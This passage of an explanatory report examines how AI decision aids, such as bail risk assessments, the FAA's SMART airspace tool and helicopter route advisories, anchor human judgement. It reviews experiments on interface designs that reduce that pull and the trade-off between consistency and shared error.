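The result also does not show that judges made a mistake. A judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so she had no reason to give it extra weight as a prediction. But she could reasonably use it as evidence of how much risk elected legislators were willing to accept.

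A change in bail decisions may have little effect on how many people are in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms based on risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, because she measured whether judges required money bail, and some defendants would have paid it and gone home.

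### SMART and the claims at its launch

On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART in the Washington, D.C., region, which has three major airports. The system combines 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing to predict where congestion will occur, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. It then suggests changes to flight schedules and routes. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained in Newsbeast's *Η FAA έθεσε σε λειτουργία σύστημα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* that if several aircraft are due to land at the same airport at the same time, SMART could propose small route changes to spread them out.

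FAA staff review every recommendation SMART makes, and local managers decide on its scheduling proposals. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Most of the checking should therefore fall on planners and managers, while officials say controllers will benefit.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART would greatly reduce delays, lower ticket prices and make controllers' work less stressful. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the system and so could not comment on its effect on controllers. Dave Riley, a former controller, doubted that SMART would do much about the staff shortage, which forces many controllers to work overtime.

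Duffy's claims at the launch are predictions, not evidence that SMART has changed anyone's workload or judgement. Neither the FAA nor independent researchers appear to have published results since.

Spreading flights out could make a controller's busiest periods easier even if she never sees one of SMART's proposals. But the FAA also expects the tool to increase capacity, and extra flights could cancel out the relief.

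The FAA plans to introduce SMART in other regions gradually, so researchers could compare regions that already have it with those that don't yet, as He and colleagues compared developers who started using AI at different times. The FAA could also ask managers to record their own plan before they see SMART's proposals on randomly chosen days, to learn whether SMART affects their judgement.

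## Trials of interface changes that reduce the pull

Designers can change what the system suggests by showing several analyses at once, withholding some advice or matching it to the individual controller. They can also keep the same advice and change when people see it or how long they have to consider it. Other options are to show what is possible instead of what to do, or to offer advice only to people who seem to need it.

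Any of these changes may use up the time the advisory was meant to save, so a trial has to measure the operator's workload as well as accuracy and the suggestion's influence.

### Seeing the case before the suggestion

If a controller looks at the traffic before she sees an advisory listing six aircraft to turn, she can judge the traffic without looking for evidence that six need turning. When the list appears, she already has her own view to compare it with.

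In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested whether the order in which people see an anchor and background information affects their answers to general knowledge questions, such as the length of the Nile. They recruited 312 people and analysed the answers of the 289 who passed their attention checks. Some participants saw an anchor that was clearly too high or too low, then read background information and gave an estimate. Others read the background information before they saw the anchor.

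The anchor had more influence when people saw it before the background information. The average index was 0.51 for these people and 0.68 for those who saw the anchor afterwards. This index divides the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so lower values mean stronger anchoring, unlike in the index that compares two groups. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 20, an index of 0.51 would mean an estimate of about 61, and an index of 0.68 an estimate of about 74.

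The paper's statistics are inconsistent, however. It reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 range its theory predicted. But its means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, and its test statistic implies about 0.76. The effect may be real, but these figures are weak support for the theory. Wu and colleagues also provide their preregistrations only on request, so readers cannot easily check whether the analysis followed the plan.

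In another experiment, with 175 participants in the analysis, Wu and colleagues asked people to remember a two-digit or six-digit number while they answered. Order mattered more with six digits, and more for people with a small working memory. The effect was 0.61 standard deviations in the third of participants with the smallest working memory and 0.24 in the third with the largest. If advisories work the same way, order would matter most when controllers are busy, which is also when they have the least time to look at the traffic first.

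### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

In these experiments, nobody had to commit to an answer before seeing the anchor. Asking operators to record their own judgement first is a stronger measure, because they then have to notice if they change their minds. The analysts who stated a preference followed their AI agent less often, but they had not been randomly chosen to state one.

A model can still influence people considerably after they have recorded their own judgement. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the prices of 30 apartments in New York and then review their answers. People who saw a statistical model's estimates during the review changed 67% of their answers, compared with 29% for people who reviewed them without help. The model reduced people's average error by about $105,000, so much of this influence was beneficial. Everyone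 gave a first estimate, so the experiment can't show whether giving one made people less likely to follow the model.

Having operators record their own judgement first also removes the main way an advisory saves time. In the earlier illustration, a controller who accepted 80% of proposals averaged 17 seconds per decision, compared with 30 without the advisory. If she has to make her own decision before seeing each proposal, her average rises to 41 seconds.

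The organisation could ask for her own judgement on only some decisions. If it asked for one in five, she would average about 22 seconds per decision and keep more than half of the time saved. But this would directly protect only the decisions for which she recorded a judgement.

### Giving people longer to decide

People in a hurry may settle for the first acceptable answer near the suggestion, and extra time lets them move further from it. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people with longer to decide were less anchored on AI predictions. They then divided a limited amount of time so that people had longer on cases where the AI was less confident. Together with an explanation, this helped people when the AI was unsure and wrong.

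Extra time may work by improving people's own judgements rather than by removing the bias. That would fit the earlier findings that time pressure increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI but had no detectable effect when the anchors were arbitrary. If this explanation is right, extra time will help operators who can use it to learn more about the case, but not those who have no more information to examine.

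The apartment experiment also suggests that reviewing estimates is not enough by itself to make them much more accurate. People who reviewed their estimates without help reduced their average error by about $7,600, a change that could be due to chance. Another group reviewed random pairs of apartments, which took longer, and improved by only about $400. Neither group saw a suggestion, however, so these results are weak evidence on whether extra time helps people move away from one.

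If the controller spent 15 seconds checking each proposal instead of 10, her average time per decision would rise from 17 to 22 seconds, and she would have to accept 57% of proposals to save time, rather than 43%. If she spent the extra five seconds on only one proposal in five, her average would be 18 seconds. But the system would have to identify which of its proposals were doubtful, and it may not detect when it lacks an important piece of information.

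### Showing what is possible instead of what to do

A constraint display shows operators the limits on what they can safely do and leaves the choice to them. For example, an air traffic controller might see which headings would bring an aircraft into conflict, but no recommended heading. Because the display proposes no interventions, operators cannot take the length of a list of suggestions as a sign of how much action is normal.

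Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared such a display with an advisory in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots, with an average of 1,500 flight hours, flew to three targets in order. They had to avoid areas of bad weather and take the shortest safe route. Each pilot used three displays:

- a map of the targets and bad weather
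- the same map with a suggested route
- the same map with all the safe places to turn and the extra distance each would add.

The last display, the constraint display, showed extra distance with ellipses around the direct path. A turn anywhere on one ellipse makes the route longer by the same amount, because the distances from any point on an ellipse to two fixed points add up to the same total. The ellipses marked increases of one to four kilometres, and pilots could choose a turning point themselves.

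The software behind the advisory and the constraint display evaluated only routes with a single turn. Friesen and colleagues created two situations in which it was inadequate. In one, the shortest route passed through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software did not account for it. The table lists how many pilots chose the best route.

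| Situation | Map only | Suggested route | Constraint display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two weather areas | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather that the software ignored | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The difference is statistically significant in the first situation but not in the second, after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.018, with a threshold of 0.01).

With the new weather, the suggested route ran through the bad area. The pilots could see this, and none followed it. But four of the eight still went around the side the suggestion had favoured, although the other side was shorter. They seem to have started from the suggested route and changed it just enough to make it safe, as the insufficient adjustment account would predict. They may also have wanted to save effort, because they were flying the helicopter by hand and the suggestion gave them a quick starting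 point. Two pilots chose the longer side when they had only the map, so the evidence that the suggestion caused the mistake is weak in this situation.

Pilots did no better with the constraint display than with the plain map, choosing the best route in 14 of 16 cases with each. The constraint display avoided the harm that the advisory caused, but offering no support would have avoided it too. The advisory did have some advantages. On the course without new weather, pilots never overestimated how far their remaining fuel would take them with the advisory, but they did so four times with the map and five times with the constraint display.

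When the new weather appeared, the advisory's advantage disappeared. Three of seven pilots with the advisory wrongly thought they had enough fuel for the next leg, compared with one with the constraint display and none with the map. The researchers left out the eighth pilot's fuel predictions because of a control problem. These differences could be due to chance.

Pilots still preferred the advisory overall and rated it highly even in new weather, when its suggestion was plainly wrong. Friesen (2023), in *Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters*, concludes that advisories give an illusion of better support whatever the quality of the advice. The ratings fit this conclusion, but eight people are a small sample, and some may have rated the idea of a suggested route rather than the one they received. Pilots who missed the gap may not have known that a shorter route existed. Operators'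 high ratings are therefore poor evidence that an advisory improves their decisions.

Friesen also argues that giving pilots information alone makes them more resilient to unexpected events but increases their workload. The evidence on workload is mixed. In the navigation experiment, pilots complained that the constraint display was hard to learn and made them "calculate and do too much", but their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between displays. In another of his experiments, where pilots had to avoid obstacles ahead, workload tended to be lower with a constraint display. Such a display may be easy to use for judging whether the helicopter can clear an obstacle, but harder to use for planning a route.

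A constraint display can also influence what people consider. The Delft display marked only places for a single turn, and one pilot who used it missed the gap. A display that made some aircraft look more constrained than others could influence which ones controllers checked, as the highlighting did in the experiment by Bowden and colleagues.

### Offering help only when an operator needs it

A system can also withhold suggestions until an operator seems to be struggling. The operator then forms her own view of most situations and has fewer suggestions to check. The designer has to decide how much difficulty should trigger a suggestion.

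*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared three triggering thresholds in a simplified air traffic control task. The 18 participants were students and staff at Delft who had some experience of such tasks, but none was a professional controller. The researchers left out the data of two who performed much worse than the rest.

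The system checked whether each heading change created new conflicts that a better heading would have avoided. It started to propose solutions after one, two or three such changes, depending on the threshold, and stopped proposing new ones after 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal before the system carried it out. They also managed the same traffic without proposals, with the sector rotated each time so that they would not recognise it.

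A lower threshold led to more advisories. When one poor decision triggered help, the system spent an average of 24% of the time in advisory mode. In that condition, participants created about eight new conflicts themselves, significantly fewer than when it took three poor decisions to trigger help or when the system gave no advice. The automation created three when it handled the same traffic alone.

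With the lowest threshold, participants also turned aircraft less often than with the highest threshold or without advice. We would expect the opposite if more advisories had mainly made them feel that more action was normal. But a good solution prevents later conflicts, which could have reduced the number of turns enough to hide a smaller anchoring effect. The number of advisories also depended on participants' own decisions, and the advisories came over a 15-minute run rather than in one list, so the experiment can't replace one that varies the length of a list.

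Although there were fewer turns, the total number of actions, including accepting and rejecting proposals, stayed about the same or rose slightly as the threshold fell. Neither measure of workload changed significantly. On the NASA-TLX, mental demand was slightly lower with the two lower thresholds, but effort and frustration were slightly higher.

Participants accepted about 85% of the proposals. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that more frequent help increased frustration and reduced acceptance, but neither the acceptance ratings nor the share of accepted proposals differed significantly between thresholds. A plausible reason for frustration, based on participants' comments, is that some had knowingly created a conflict because they planned to turn one of the aircraft again later. The system had no information about the later turn, so it treated the first one as a mistake and proposed something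 else.

An advisory that conflicts with the operator's own plan also adds work, because she has to reconsider decisions she thought were settled. Professional controllers probably plan further ahead than the students did, so a system that evaluates each turn separately could interrupt them unnecessarily even more often.

IJtsma and colleagues measured how often people accepted advice but not how much it changed their decisions, so their results do not show that rarer advisories have less influence. Each advisory might even have more influence when it is rare. A controller who knows that the system gives advice only after a poor decision may take an advisory as a sign that she has lost control of the traffic, in which case it would influence her before she had read it.

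### When a common reference point is useful

A suggestion's pull may also be useful. Controllers who differ on how much action is normal may treat identical traffic very differently. A common reference point could make their decisions more predictable, which would help the next controller on shift or a colleague in the neighbouring sector. In other settings, consistency is a matter of fairness. Two defendants with the same record should not receive different bail decisions because they came before different judges.

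Grgić-Hlača and colleagues designed their apartment experiment to test whether algorithms can make people more consistent. Their 643 participants reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. Some saw the model's price, while others got subtler guidance by seeing pairs of apartments that they had probably put in a different order from most people. For instance, a participant who had priced apartment B above apartment A, when most people would have done the reverse, might see the two together and could then change either price. Some participants also learned why they were seeing each pair.

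The table lists the average changes after the review. The last column measures consistency by how much closer a person's estimate came to the average of everyone's estimates for the same apartment.

| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Fall in error | Fall in distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, without help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
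| In random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| In pairs they had probably misordered | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| In the same kind of pairs, with the reason | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

Reviewing the chosen pairs of estimates improved people's accuracy about a third as much as seeing the model's price did, and their consistency about a fifth as much. Part of the gap arises because people who reviewed pairs saw only some of their estimates again. Telling them why they were seeing a pair made no significant difference, so choosing which estimates they reconsidered seems to have been enough to influence them.

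The subtler guidance took more work, because people spent longer reviewing pairs than single apartments. But designers can use it without knowing the right answers. The model that chose the pairs learned from people's comparisons, while the model that suggested prices had to be trained on real prices. For many operational decisions, such as how many aircraft to turn, nobody has a list of correct answers to train on.

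A suggestion that makes people agree also makes them share its mistakes. Whether this matters depends partly on how the organisation uses their judgements. Suppose that n people make independent errors with variance V₁, the system's errors have variance V₂, and everyone gives the system's figure a weight of w. The error variance of their average is then

(1 − w)² V₁ / n + w² V₂.

Adding more people reduces the first term but not the second, because they all received the same figure. If both variances are 4 and everyone gives the system half the weight, one person's error variance falls from 4 to 2, but the variance of a ten-person average rises from 0.4 to 1.1. With these numbers, a shared suggestion improves the average of two people, makes no difference with three and worsens it with four or more.

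Advice that improves individual decisions can therefore make a panel's judgement worse. When one person decides each case, as a controller or a bail judge usually does, a common reference point from a good system is likely to help. When an organisation asks several experts for independent opinions, it should collect them before any of the experts sees the system's figure.

The formula assumes that people's errors cancel out when averaged, which is often untrue. Participants in the apartment experiment tended to underestimate prices, and adding more participants would not have corrected this. When people share an error, a system whose error is smaller or in the opposite direction can improve even a large group's average.

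A shared error does the most harm when its effects add up and nobody has an independent standard to compare it with. Suppose an advisory always proposes too many turns. Without it, some controllers would turn too many aircraft and others too few, and a supervisor who noticed the differences might ask who was right. If the advisory led them all to turn too many, their agreement would look like good practice while delays built up across every sector.

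The subtler guidance carries a similar risk because it steers people towards the majority. The majority was usually right in this case, and the model's ordering of pairs matched the true prices 88.5% of the time. But if most people had misjudged a particular kind of apartment, the review would have encouraged the minority who priced it correctly to change their answers.
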